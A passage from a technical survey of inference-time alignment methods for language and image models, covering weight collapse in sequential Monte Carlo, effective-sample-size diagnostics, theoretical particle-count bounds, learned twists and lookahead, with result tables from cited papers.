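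Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, give a rigorous proof for the Gaussian case, with an extra factor of log d in the condition. They also show that collapse depends less on the number of components than on an effective dimension, the sum of the components' variances relative to the observation noise. If this sum stays finite as components are added, the weights do not collapse. Lowering λ raises all the weights to a fixed power below 1, which only delays the collapse.

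Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, reviews a formula for the size of the largest weight:

E[1/w_max] ≈ 1 + √(2 log N)/τ

Here τ² is the variance of the log-weights. The formula assumes that the log-weights are close to normal and that √(log N) is much smaller than τ. With a variance of 100 and 1,000 particles, it gives 1.37, so the largest weight averages at least 0.73. To keep that figure constant as τ² grows, N must grow like exp(τ²/2), which equals exp(L) for normal log-weights. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) estimates that a simple system with 200 independent components needs at least 10¹¹ particles.

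For text, if final scores lie between 0 and 1, the variance of λ r̂ is at most λ²/4 however long the answer is, so d should not be read as the number of tokens. Length matters when every token or step adds its own term to the log-weight. This happens in the particle filter of Puri and colleagues, which adds up the scores from all steps. It also happens whenever the proposal q differs from the base model π_ref, because each token then contributes log(π_ref/q). If each of 512 tokens independently adds a variance of 0.02, the total is about 10, and without resampling one sample in 28,000 is effective.

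### What resampling costs

Resampling prevents small imbalances from multiplying. Suppose an answer has four blocks, each adding an independent variance of 1 to the log-weight. If SMC resamples between blocks, the ESS is about 37 per cent at the end of each block, compared with 1.8 per cent for the whole answer without resampling.

But those figures of 37 per cent don't mean the final population is as good as 370 independent answers, because with each resampling more of the survivors share the same opening text. With 1,000 particles and independent draws at each resampling, about 490 of the original particles still have descendants after the first block, 320 after the second and 230 after the third. Copies differ only in the text generated after copying, so later steps can't remove a first-block mistake that all the survivors share.

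This loss occurs even when the weights are equal. *Keep the Lineages Alive* proves that independent draws from N equally weighted particles delete about a third of them, leaving 10.3 of 16 on average. Resampling this way at every step leaves 16 particles with a single common ancestor after about 30 steps. Many systems therefore resample only when the ESS falls below N/2. Systematic and stratified resampling delete no particles when the weights are equal.

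The same paper measured the loss in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions block by block instead of writing from left to right. A lineage is the set of particles that descend from one starting particle. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 final answers is right. The comparison method, LP-SMC, uses a scheme called Chopthin to leave moderately uneven weights unchanged. It also raises very small weights to 1/N of the largest.

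| Model and task | Lineages left, standard | Coverage, standard | Lineages left, LP-SMC | Coverage, LP-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 5.2 | 90.8% | 10.0 | 94.2% |
| LLaDA-1.5, MATH-500 | 2.7 | 54.2% | 7.0 | 63.6% |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 78.5% | 4.4 | 89.9% |
| Dream-7B, MATH-500 | 1.6 | 44.2% | 5.4 | 58.8% |

With Dream-7B on GSM8K, the standard method's 16 final particles contained an average of only 1.2 distinct texts. With LLaDA-1.5 on the same benchmark, systematic resampling raised the number of lineages from 5.2 to 6.2 but left coverage at 90.8 per cent. Drawing copies more evenly helps little if most particles already have almost no weight.

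In these runs, the weights came from the model's confidence in its own tokens. When they came from a process reward model instead, LP-SMC still raised coverage in all four settings, but final accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.2 points. The system returned the highest-scoring answer. With more lineages, there are more right answers to choose from but also more wrong answers with inflated scores, which may be why the extra coverage did so little for accuracy.

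Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, found a milder loss in ordinary left-to-right models. They target the square of the base model's probabilities and use no reward model. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 32 particles yielded 13.0 distinct texts under systematic resampling and 15.2 under Chopthin. Across three models and five benchmarks, Chopthin raised coverage in 13 of 15 cases. But accuracy often did not improve when the system picked its answer at random according to the weights, because correct answers did not get higher weights.

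### How collapse affects overoptimization

When its weights collapse, soft best-of-n behaves almost exactly like best-of-n. If the top scorer has 94 per cent of the weight, the random draw returns it 94 per cent of the time, so the system is about as likely to return an overrated answer as best-of-n with the same number of candidates. The developer may believe that λ limits the strength of selection when n actually does.

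Having too few samples also limits how far the output can move from the base model. As in best-of-n, no answer becomes more than n times as likely, so the KL divergence from the base model is at most log n. The notebook target at λ = 20 has a divergence of 3.84, but six candidates allow at most 1.8. Since that target is a bad one, falling short of it is an advantage:

| Candidates | Runs with no $48 answer | ESS in those runs | ESS in a typical other run | Right answers |
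|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 3 | 1.0 | 93% |
| 50 | 61% | 25 | 1.1 | 62% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 250 | 6 | 13% |

A developer who tests λ = 20 with only six candidates may conclude that the setting is safe and expect that adding candidates can only improve the results. Developers therefore need to choose λ with the number of candidates that the deployed system will use, and test it again whenever that number rises.

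With 50 candidates, a run that draws no $48 answers has a healthy-looking ESS of 25, but it has missed the answers that make up 89 per cent of the target. If one $48 answer appears, it takes 94 per cent of the weight and the ESS drops to 1.1. This low ESS correctly indicates that the sample is too small for the target. Adding candidates would fix the sampling but make the answers worse, so it is better here to lower λ.

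The same limit on particle movement applies to image generators. Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Ψ-Sampler* that particles started from the base distribution cover high-reward regions poorly, and that later SMC steps can do little to move them there. They instead use much of their computation to choose better starting points.

### What to log

Four quantities are cheap to record and catch different problems.

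| Quantity | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| ESS at each step | From the weights just before resampling | Close to 1, or a sudden drop at one step |
| Largest normalised weight | From the same weights, averaged over runs | Far above 1/N |
| Distinct ancestors | Number the particles after their first piece of text and copy the number at every resampling | A handful left well before the end |
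| Spread of the estimate of Z | Multiply the average weights of all the steps, and compare the results over repeated runs | Runs that differ by large factors |

The ESS has to be calculated from the weights before resampling, because standard resampling makes all the weights equal, which resets the ESS to N. The number of ancestors should be reported with a count of distinct final texts because, as Ahmadi and colleagues point out, separate lineages can end in the same text and one lineage can split into several.

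Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend stopping when the largest weight averages below a threshold such as 0.01. Many users instead estimate the variance of their result from the weights and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this test is unreliable. For any chosen tolerance, it will very probably pass by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart the target and proposal are. The 0.01 threshold suits simulations with thousands of draws. With 16 particles, the largest weight cannot be below 0.06, so it has to be compared with 1/N.

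The largest weight can also be misleading, as Chatterjee and Diaconis show with an example much like the notebook problem. The proposal picks one of many points uniformly, and the target puts half its probability on one of them. Until that point is sampled, all the weights are equal, so the largest weight is small and the ESS is at its maximum.

Repeated runs can reveal a collapse that a single run misses. With 50 notebook candidates at λ = 20, the estimate of Z is about a ninth of its true value in a run without a $48 answer and nearly twice the true value in a run with one. Ten such runs are almost certain to include both kinds, so their estimates will differ widely. But ten runs of six candidates would all miss the $48 answers 55 per cent of the time, and their estimates would then agree fairly well. The check therefore depends on the total number of draws, because no diagnostic can detect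 an answer that has never appeared.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines another version of the ESS as N divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. For the four particles with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, it is 3.4, compared with an ordinary ESS of 2.9. For soft best-of-n, this version also measures selection. The logarithm of the ratio of n to this ESS, averaged over many sets of candidates, is Phan and colleagues' upper bound on how far the output has moved from the base model.

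A high ESS at intermediate steps is also weak evidence that the scorer is good. If a process reward model gives every partial answer the same score, all the weights are 1 and the ESS stays at N until the final scores are applied at the last step. Overconfident early scores make the ESS drop early. The ESS calculation doesn't use the true reward at any step, so it can't show whether the target is good.

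### Sampling without a weighted population

Collapse is a problem of weighted populations, and a method that keeps only one partial answer avoids it. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, use rejection sampling at every step:

1. Draw a next piece of text from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability V̂(new)/M, or with certainty if V̂(new) exceeds M.
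3. If it fails, draw another piece and try again.
4. After an acceptance, move on to the next step.

If M is the highest value V̂ can take, this rule samples exactly from the process that V̂ defines, but for scores between 0 and 1 a single step may need up to e^λ draws on average. The new method instead learns a ceiling M(old) for each partial answer, which V̂(new) exceeds with probability at most δ. The rule accepts pieces above the ceiling less often than it should relative to the rest, which causes an error. A lower δ reduces this error but raises the ceilings, so the rule rejects more draws.

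In a two-dimensional test where only about one base sample in 1,000 earned any reward, the learned ceilings needed 5.5 times the computation of an unguided sample, while ordinary rejection sampling needed 69 times. Madhow and colleagues also asked LLaDA-8B for a story of three sentences beginning with A, B and C, and gave a third of a point for each correct letter. Unguided stories scored 0.77 and best-of-2 scored 0.89. At λ = 10, learned ceilings scored 0.92 with 1.6 times the unguided computation, and ordinary rejection sampling needed 12.6 times to match that score. The good match with rejection sampling is an experimental result, because these runs used δ = 0.5, at which the paper's bound on total variation is at least 1 and so guarantees nothing.

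Unlike SMC, the method has no lineages to lose, and it can use 1.2 or 1.6 times the base computation, whereas SMC needs at least two particles. Madhow and colleagues say that existing theory for SMC requires the number of particles to grow without limit, but Golowich and colleagues have since given bounds for a finite number. However, the method has to learn the ceilings in advance, and it cannot correct a wrong V̂. Lowering δ brings the output closer to the process that V̂ defines, even if that process differs from the tilted target, whereas SMC weights can correct such errors as N grows. In the two-dimensional test, errors in V̂ left the output short of the tilted target. Madhow and colleagues compensated by running the method three times and keeping the top scorer, which adds best-of-n selection on top of the target.

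## How proposal quality and partial-answer scores set the number of particles

The warning signs of weight collapse appear only once a system is running, so a developer planning ahead needs to estimate how many particles SMC will need. The number is harder to estimate than for soft best-of-n, because resampling makes the particles depend on one another. Golowich and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any number of particles. It depends on how many steps an answer has, how often the base model proposes good next pieces, and how accurate the scores for partial answers are.

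### Step-by-step coverage and the chi-square gap

An ideal sampler for the tilted target writes each next piece V*(new)/V*(old) times as often as the base model does, where V* is the value function. Action-level coverage, C_act, is the largest such ratio at any step. If only a tenth of the possible next sentences lead to a high-reward answer, and the rest contribute almost nothing to V*(old), then C_act is about 10.

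The other quantity measures errors in the scores. Let P_h be the distribution we get by drawing answers from the tilted target and cutting them off after h steps. It gives each partial answer a probability proportional to π_ref × V*. SMC has only the process reward model's estimate V̂, so at step h it steers the particles towards P̂_h, which is proportional to π_ref × V̂. Let C_χ be the largest value of χ²(P_h ‖ P̂_h) over all steps. If μ is the distribution of SMC's output, then

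TV(μ, π_λ) ≤ √(H² · C_act · (C_χ + 1) / N)

With 16 steps, C_act = 2 and C_χ = 1, lowering the bound to 0.1 takes 102,400 particles. With the same two constants, it would take 105 million if each token of a 512-token answer counted as a step. Longer steps reduce the number of steps, H, but tend to increase C_act, because more can change within one step.

These numbers are far too pessimistic to use as settings, so the new bound is more useful for showing which properties of a problem make it hard. When the whole answer is one step, SMC is soft best-of-n and the bound becomes √(C_act/N). For the notebook problem at λ = 5, C_act is 7.8, so a bound of 0.1 requires 780 candidates. The earlier KL bound for soft best-of-n guarantees the same accuracy with only 55. With 32 particles, perfect scores and C_act = 2, the new bound already reaches 1 at four steps.

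Some scoring errors increase the chi-square gap much more than others. The gap is the average of P_h/P̂_h over partial answers from P_h, minus one. Suppose V̂ overrates dead ends so much that they make up half of P̂_h, but is otherwise accurate. Then the ratio is 2 for every useful partial answer, and the gap is 1. Half the particles are wasted, and doubling N makes up for it. If V̂ is instead accurate except that it scores 1 per cent of the useful partial answers 10,000 times too low, the gap is about 99, because SMC almost always deletes these partial answers and the rare survivors later receive enormous weights.

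A sampler that loses 1 per cent of its target at each step isn't that bad, so Golowich and colleagues prove a second bound for such cases. For any threshold M ≥ 1,

TV(μ, π_λ) ≤ H · √(M · C_act / N) + Σ_h P_h(P_h/P̂_h ≥ M)

In the example, with 16 steps and M = 1, the underrated partial answers add at most 0.15 to the bound, instead of multiplying the number of particles by a hundred.

### Where the bound comes from

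The proof is worth following because it justifies one of the diagnostics from the last section, the spread of the estimate of Z. Let Ẑ be the estimate from one run (the product of the average weights, times V̂ of the empty answer), and let ν(y) be the share of the final weight that belongs to answer y. Averaged over runs, and for any number of particles,

E[Ẑ · ν(y)] = Z · π_λ(y)

If Ẑ always equalled Z, SMC would sample from the tilted target exactly. Since it doesn't, the error for answer y is

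Z · |E[ν(y)] − π_λ(y)| = |E[(Z − Ẑ) · ν(y)]| ≤ E[|Z − Ẑ| · ν(y)]

The shares ν(y) add up to one, so summing over all answers gives

TV(μ, π_λ) ≤ E|Ẑ − Z| / (2Z)

If the estimates are off by 20 per cent on average, the sampling error is therefore at most 0.1.

Each step adds at most √(C_act(C_χ + 1)/N) to the average relative error of Ẑ, so H steps add at most H times that. The published theorem omits the factor of one half. Including it would cut the particle numbers above to a quarter.

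The variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with H even when C_act and C_χ are both at most 2. Adding up variances, the usual way to show that errors from different steps partly cancel and that the total grows like √H, therefore doesn't work in general. In Golowich and colleagues' example, the base model almost never writes a certain opening, and V̂ overrates that opening more and more until halfway through the answer, after which the error gradually shrinks. Nearly every run misses the opening and goes well, but the very rare run that includes it has such a large estimate halfway through that it dominates the variance.

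The exact identity also suggests correcting SMC's output by returning a run's answer only with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starting again. If V̂ is within a constant factor C_∞ of V* for every partial answer, the number of particles then needs to grow only about as fast as H, rather than H², and reducing the error tenfold requires only slightly more particles and restarts.

### Why perfect scores are not enough

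If the scores are perfect (V̂ = V*), a single answer guided by them is an exact sample from the tilted target. Surprisingly, SMC still makes errors in this case, and these errors grow with the length of the answer.

Suppose each step adds either word A or word B, the base model picks each with equal probability, and A doubles the score. In the target distribution, each word is then A with probability 2/3. SMC with four particles picks A only 62.7 per cent of the time. After 400 steps, answers from the target contain 267 A's on average, with a standard deviation of 9.4, while SMC's answers average 251. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.6. With 32 particles, SMC picks A 66.2 per cent of the time and the distance is about 0.08.

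The bias comes from dividing the weights by their sum. When unusually many particles draw the first word, the sum is larger and each of them gets a smaller share, whereas when few draw it, the share is larger but goes to fewer particles. With one particle the share is always 1, so the scores have no effect. Golowich and colleagues use this example to prove that SMC needs at least on the order of √H particles even with perfect scores and C_act = 2. Their upper bound in that case grows like H², and they leave the true rate open.

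They also propose a variant that avoids the problem, SMC with rejection sampling. It replaces weighting and resampling with the following procedure at each step:

1. Pick one of the N current particles at random.
2. Draw a next piece for it from the base model.
3. Keep the result with probability V̂(new)/(η · V̂(old)).
4. Repeat until there are N new particles.

The constant η must be at least as large as the largest ratio V̂(new)/V̂(old), so that the probability never exceeds 1. The decision to keep a piece doesn't depend on what the other particles drew. The bound becomes

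TV(μ, π_λ) ≤ (1/√N) · Σ_h √χ²(P_h ‖ P̂_h)

which is zero when the scores are perfect, even with one particle. The table compares the numbers of particles that bring each bound down to 0.1, for 16 steps, C_act = 2 and the same chi-square gap at every step before the last.

| Chi-square gap | Ordinary SMC | With rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51,200 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 51,712 | 225 |
| 1 | 102,400 | 22,500 |
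| 10 | 563,200 | 225,000 |

Each kept particle takes about η draws, so with η = 2 the work per particle roughly doubles. The variant helps most when the scores are good. With poor scores, both methods need impractically many particles.

### Scores that come too late

Neither version of SMC uses later scores to decide which particles to keep at the current step. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic, and they prove that some of these methods' failures are not caused by limited computing power. On some very long problems, a myopic method with fewer than log H/(4 log log H) particles almost never returns an answer from a set that holds at least half of the target's probability, even if it can look up V̂ for every possible partial answer of the current length. This happens with C_act = 2 and scores that are never wrong by more than a factor of e³, or about 20.

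To see why, suppose the score shows whether a choice was good only one step after the choice. With a single particle, the method has to guess. With two, it could keep one particle on each option until the score arrives, so the proof delays the score further and fills the delay with a smaller problem of the same kind. A method that keeps both options then has fewer particles for each copy of the smaller problem, while a method that drops one early has to guess which to drop. For any fixed number of particles, repeating this construction enough times produces a problem on which the method fails.

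This result has limited practical importance, because the formula gives only 1.3 particles for a million steps. But it shows that no myopic method can work for answers of every length with a fixed number of particles, even when the scores are never wrong by more than a constant factor.

Another way to deal with late scores is to delete text. VGB, a sampler that Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows a single partial answer and at each step either adds a token or deletes the last one. The probability of adding a given token is proportional to its base probability times V̂(new), and the probability of deleting is proportional to V̂(old). With perfect scores, it adds and deletes equally often. If the scores drop after a bad token, deletion becomes more likely.

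VGB tolerates constant-factor errors in V̂, but its running time grows like H², and each move has to wait for the one before. SMC with restarts has a similar guarantee and needs only on the order of H sequential rounds, because the particles run in parallel. Golowich and colleagues also show that the partial answers VGB visits, one branch at a time, have exactly the same distribution as those explored together by a kind of particle filter. In that filter, each particle has a random number of children, with an average of (average V̂(new))/V̂(old).

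### Errors that build up over many steps

A developer can't compute the chi-square gap without knowing V*. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, by Zhu and Lu, uses a quantity that involves only V̂, the Bellman error. This is the ε in the earlier bound for a single guided answer, where V̂(old) is always within a factor 1 + ε of the average V̂(new). The theory also assumes that V̂ never rises or falls by more than a factor L in one step. To bring the total variation error down to δ, it is then enough to have

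N ≥ L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

The table gives this number for L = 2 and δ = 0.1.

| Bellman error | 16 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| 0.01 | 12,500 | 880,000 |
| 0.1 | 27 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

If ε is at most 1/H, the exponential factor is at most e⁶ (about 400), and the total computation grows only as H². If ε is of order log(H)/H, the computation still grows polynomially, but with a higher power of H. For a fixed ε, it grows exponentially in H.

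Part of this growth is unavoidable. Zhu and Lu prove that any method that only samples from the base model and looks up scores needs time of at least order (1 + ε)^(2H/3) on some problems. Without a limit on the Bellman error, the bound is of order L^(2H/3). They prove this by hiding more than half of the target's probability among so many possible answers that a method with less time almost always misses it. However, the lower bound is far below the upper bound. For 64 steps and ε = 0.1, it is about 58 before constants, compared with 9 × 10¹⁹ in the table.

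This is consistent with the result of Golowich and colleagues, who need only polynomially many particles even when the scores are wrong by a constant factor at every step, because the errors in their setting don't build up. If V̂ is 10 per cent too high relative to its successors at every step, it drifts from V* by a factor of about 450 over 64 steps. If the errors go in both directions and V̂ stays within a factor of 2 of V*, the Bellman error can still be large, but SMC doesn't need exponentially many particles. A Bellman error of 1/H or less keeps V̂ within a factor of e of V*, so the favourable case in Zhu and Lu's theory is also favourable under the chi-square theorem, with a gap of at most 1.4.

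| | Chi-square theorem | Bellman theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of V̂ | Average over partial answers from the target | Every possible partial answer |
| Change in one step | V* can rise by a factor of at most C_act | V̂ can rise or fall by a factor of at most L |
| Growth of N with length | H² | H, if ε is at most 1/H |
| Growth of N with accuracy | 1/δ² | 1/δ |

The single-step assumption matters more than it seems to, because a fatal mistake in a proof can lower V* from nearly e^λ to 1. At λ = 5 this means L = 148, and L⁶ is about 10¹³. The chi-square theorem does not limit how far V* can fall, and V* can rise by a large factor only if the base model rarely writes the piece that raises it. Average accuracy is also a more realistic assumption for a learned scorer, which will surely be badly wrong about some strange partial answer. The Bellman theorem is stronger when the scores are consistent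 everywhere and the developer wants a very small error.

Both theories assume the final score is correct, so they bound sampling error, not overoptimization of a wrong final reward. In the notebook problem at λ = 20, treated as a single step, C_act is 89 because the $48 answers are 89 times as likely under the target as under the base model. Under the chi-square theorem, reducing the error to 0.1 then takes about 8,900 particles. Those particles would approximate a target that is right 11 per cent of the time.

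### Do these quantities predict anything on real models?

Golowich and colleagues tested both quantities on the prompt-switching task described earlier. The base and the target in this task are the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with different prompts. The exact reward for an answer is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, and the same ratio for a partial text is V*.

An experiment on scoring errors used the same prompt for the base and the target, such as a request for a scene about a dragon negotiating peace, then distorted V̂ to pull the text towards another style, such as a news article. The distortion was strongest at the start and disappeared by the last of the 64 tokens. The experiment covered 50 styles, with 32 particles and 200 runs for each. SMC's sampling error tended to be larger when the distortion moved the intermediate target further from the true one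 (correlation 0.81). In a companion test with 32-token texts and perfect scores, the error was larger for prompts where the base model covered the target less well.

This is good evidence that both quantities matter, but weak evidence for the bound itself. Chi-square divergences were too noisy to estimate, so Golowich and colleagues measured KL divergences. They mention that the chi-square gaps were far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these runs. Their stand-in for coverage was the KL divergence of the target from the base model, divided by the length. This quantity also determines how many samples ordinary importance sampling needs, so the test can't show that coverage at each step is what matters. They measured sampling error by comparing average log-probabilities under the two prompts, which can match even when the distributions differ.

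The theory was less accurate on maths problems. SMC beat best-of-32 on MATH500 and on most AIME problems, using a small Qwen2.5 base model and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Golowich and colleagues also varied how sharply the process reward model separated good partial answers from bad ones on ten of the MATH500 problems. A larger chi-square gap often came with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

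They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also some right ones. Any loss of right solutions increases the chi-square gap, whereas accuracy depends only on whether the remaining solutions are right. For example, suppose 10 per cent of partial answers use a correct method A, 10 per cent use a correct method B, and 80 per cent are wrong, with scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Multiplying the log-odds of every score by four changes the scores to 0.996, 0.033 and 0.004.

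| | Method A | Method B | Wrong | Chi-square gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True target | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Original scores | 30% | 11% | 59% | 2.1 |
| Sharper scores | 94% | 3% | 3% | 7.4 |

The sharper scores more than triple the gap because they almost eliminate method B, while the share of correct partial answers rises from 41 to 97 per cent.

There is probably a second reason. The theorem assumes an exact final score, but on these problems the system apparently used only the process reward model to score finished answers as well as partial ones. Sharpening those scores changes the distribution that SMC approaches, much as raising λ does. Accuracy would then improve for the same reason as in the notebook problem between λ = 0 and λ = 5, and it could fall again if the model gave a wrong method the highest score. Ten problems are too few to separate these explanations. Under either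 one, a developer who cares only about right answers shouldn't choose a process reward model by its chi-square gap alone.

### Drawing better next pieces

Every particle that resampling deletes is wasted computation, so it helps to propose better text to begin with. The locally optimal proposal draws each next piece with probability proportional to its base probability times V̂(new). After the usual correction for not drawing from the base model, the weight of the new particle is

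(average of V̂(new) over the base model's next pieces) / V̂(old)

This depends only on the old partial answer, so the weights no longer vary with the current draw. The Bellman error is the most these weights can differ from 1.

In the earlier example, four particles shared an opening with a score of 0.4, and after each added a sentence, their scores were 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. If those four sentences are the only possible ones and the base model finds them equally likely, the locally optimal proposal draws them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Every weight is then 1, so the effective sample size is 4 instead of 2.9.

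The average is hard to compute. For single tokens, it requires scoring every token in the vocabulary, and for sentences there are too many options to list. Rejection sampling avoids computing it by drawing pieces until one passes. Zhu and Lu instead draw M candidates from the base model, choose one with probability proportional to its score, and use the candidates' average score to estimate the true average. They correct the remaining error with the accept-or-reject test on complete answers described earlier. In their analysis, M has to grow like H².

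A developer can also use a fine-tuned model as the proposal and correct for it with the factor π_ref/q. This helps only if the fine-tuned model is closer to the target than the base model is, because the correction adds noise to the weights at every token.

### Learning the partial-answer scores

In the SMC literature, a function that reweights partial samples is called a twist, and SMC that uses one is called twisted SMC. The best twist is V*, so learning a twist means training V̂ to approximate V*. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains V̂ to minimise the sum over all steps of KL(P_h ‖ P̂_h). Each update raises V̂ on partial answers from the true target P_h and lowers it on those from the current estimate P̂_h. Samples from the true target aren't readily available, so the paper approximates them with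 importance sampling or SMC.

This objective compares the same two distributions as the chi-square theorem, in the same direction, but KL penalizes their differences less. In the earlier example, where V̂ scored 1 per cent of useful partial answers 10,000 times too low, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, while the chi-square gap is 99.

The simpler alternative is regression, in which the base model completes many partial answers and V̂ learns to predict the average of exp(λ r̂). Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* that this trains V̂ mostly on text that is rare in the target. In the notebook problem at λ = 20, the answers that make up 89 per cent of the target make up only 1 per cent of the training data. Some other methods reduce the Bellman error directly by training V̂(old) to match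 the average V̂(new) at every step. Others train a classifier to distinguish the target's partial answers from the base model's.

Kim and colleagues extend the contrastive approach to discrete diffusion models, which fill in masked text. Without a learned twist, such systems usually complete each partial sample M times and average the exponentiated rewards. Raising M makes the score more accurate but takes proportionally more time. The learned twist adds less than 5 per cent to the computation needed to run the base model once. Its training reuses each finished sample from the target many times by masking it in different ways, whereas cutting short a finished answer from a left-to-right model gives only one partial answer of each length. In their experiments on text, DNA and protein design, the learned twist outperformed existing methods given the same running time, and combining it with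 a fine-tuned proposal improved the results further.

### Looking ahead

A system can also estimate V* during generation by sampling a few continuations of each partial answer and scoring them. These rollouts use information from later steps, so the lower bound for myopic methods doesn't apply. But they take a lot of compute. With 16 particles, 16 steps and 512-token answers, two full rollouts per particle at every step before the last add about 123,000 tokens to the 8,192 that SMC already generates.

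*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by looking ahead only where it's likely to matter. The method runs SMC with 16 particles and resamples when the effective sample size is low. If resampling has produced copies with low rewards, the method proposes a new last block for each copy. It then generates two short rollouts from each version, old and new, and uses a Metropolis–Hastings test to choose which version to keep. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by this method and by SMC with the same rewards but no rollouts or rewriting. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

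| Base model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 → 79.0 | 78.7 → 87.8 | 32.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.6 → 78.2 | 75.0 → 85.4 | 38.4 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.6 → 60.4 | 62.8 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 42.4 |

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues attribute the gains to lookahead, but the simpler method also lacks the rewriting step. Rewriting replaces duplicates with new text, which restores variety with or without lookahead, so it may account for some of the improvement. A test with rewriting but no rollouts would settle this.

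More computation alone doesn't seem to explain the result. On 82 HumanEval problems, SMC without lookahead stopped improving at about 73 per cent, however many particles it used, while the full method reached 94 per cent with about 144,000 tokens per problem. But the reward for code and the evaluation both run unit tests, which is close to the ideal case of a correct final score, so these results can't show what would happen with a reward model that makes mistakes.

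### Choosing where the particles start

In image generation, a system can also improve the proposal by scoring the starting noise before generating anything. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, and the starting noise largely determines the layout. Statistical theory provides a quick estimate of the finished picture from the noise, and the system can base its score on that estimate.

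Ψ-Sampler, the method of Yoon and colleagues, spends half its computation running a Markov chain to find good starting points. Each move shrinks the current noise slightly, adds fresh noise, and nudges the result in the direction that raises the estimated reward. An accept-or-reject test then corrects the chain. In the image model they used, the noise has 65,536 dimensions, so many that standard methods of this kind reject nearly every move unless the moves are tiny. The shrinking step keeps the noise normally distributed, which allows moves ten times as large.

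They compared this with ordinary SMC, which started twice as many particles from random noise, at equal total computation. When the task was to draw a requested number of objects, the average counting error fell from 5.3 to 2.9 objects, as measured by a second counting model not used for steering. When the task was to place objects in given boxes, the overlap according to a second detector rose from 0.40 to 0.47. These checks matter because a gain on the steering reward alone could be overoptimization, although two detectors may still share some mistakes.

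A chain of small moves can get stuck. If a starting point puts two of four objects in the right boxes, nearly every small change makes the picture worse, even though much better starting points exist elsewhere. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* therefore runs several chains at once, with λ divided by 1, 2, 4 and 8 in one example. Chains with a small λ hardly respond to the reward and wander widely. Every few moves, neighbouring chains may swap their current states, with probability

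min(1, exp((λ₁ − λ₂) · (r₂ − r₁)))

where chain 1 has the larger λ, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two states. The swap is certain if the wandering chain has found something better. With the same number of reward evaluations, this improved on Ψ-Sampler in both the layout and the counting task, especially for complicated prompts.

A language model starts every answer from the same empty text, so there is no starting noise to choose. The closest equivalent would be to generate extra candidates for the opening sentences.

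## When guidance during generation goes wrong

Guided decoding, tree search and SMC use scores at every step, so they can fail in two ways that best-of-n cannot. Scores may be unreliable for unfinished answers, and a bad choice at one step limits what every later step can choose from.

### Scores for unfinished answers

ARGS, the token-by-token method described earlier, scores fragments with a reward model trained only on complete answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such training doesn't determine the scores of fragments. A model that gives every fragment 0 and every complete answer its usual score fits the training comparisons equally well. Guidance with that model wouldn't change the base model's choices until the last token. Real networks seem to do better, since ARGS did raise the average reward, but the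 training doesn't guarantee it.

Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on fragments too, labeling every opening of the preferred answer as preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two fragments' scores then determines the probability that an answer starting with one beats an answer starting with the other. This worked better than ARGS and Controlled Decoding in their experiments. However, the probability refers to the answers in the comparison data, so if another model wrote them, the score still isn't the base model's value function V*.

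Process reward models for maths have a similar problem. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, point out that a partial solution can get a high score because the stronger model used to produce the training labels could finish it, even if the base model can't. The same text therefore needs a different score depending on how strong the base model is.

Early scores are also less informative than late ones. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports that the correlation between a process reward model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect scorer would show a decline, so the decline alone does not establish that the model assigns credit badly, though the paper takes it as a sign of this. A perfect scorer would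 give each partial answer its true probability p of ending up right. The correlation of p with correctness is the standard deviation of p divided by that of correctness, and p varies less at the start, when little has been decided.

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of error in a process reward model's scores. The researchers took 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems and repeatedly sampled completions of each to estimate how often it would lead to a right answer. The model's scores were consistently higher than these estimated probabilities.

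### How selection accumulates

The KL limit for best-of-n applies again at every step, as with block-level decoding. For best-of-16 the limit is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so picking the best of 16 continuations at each of ten steps allows a total of up to 18.4 nats.

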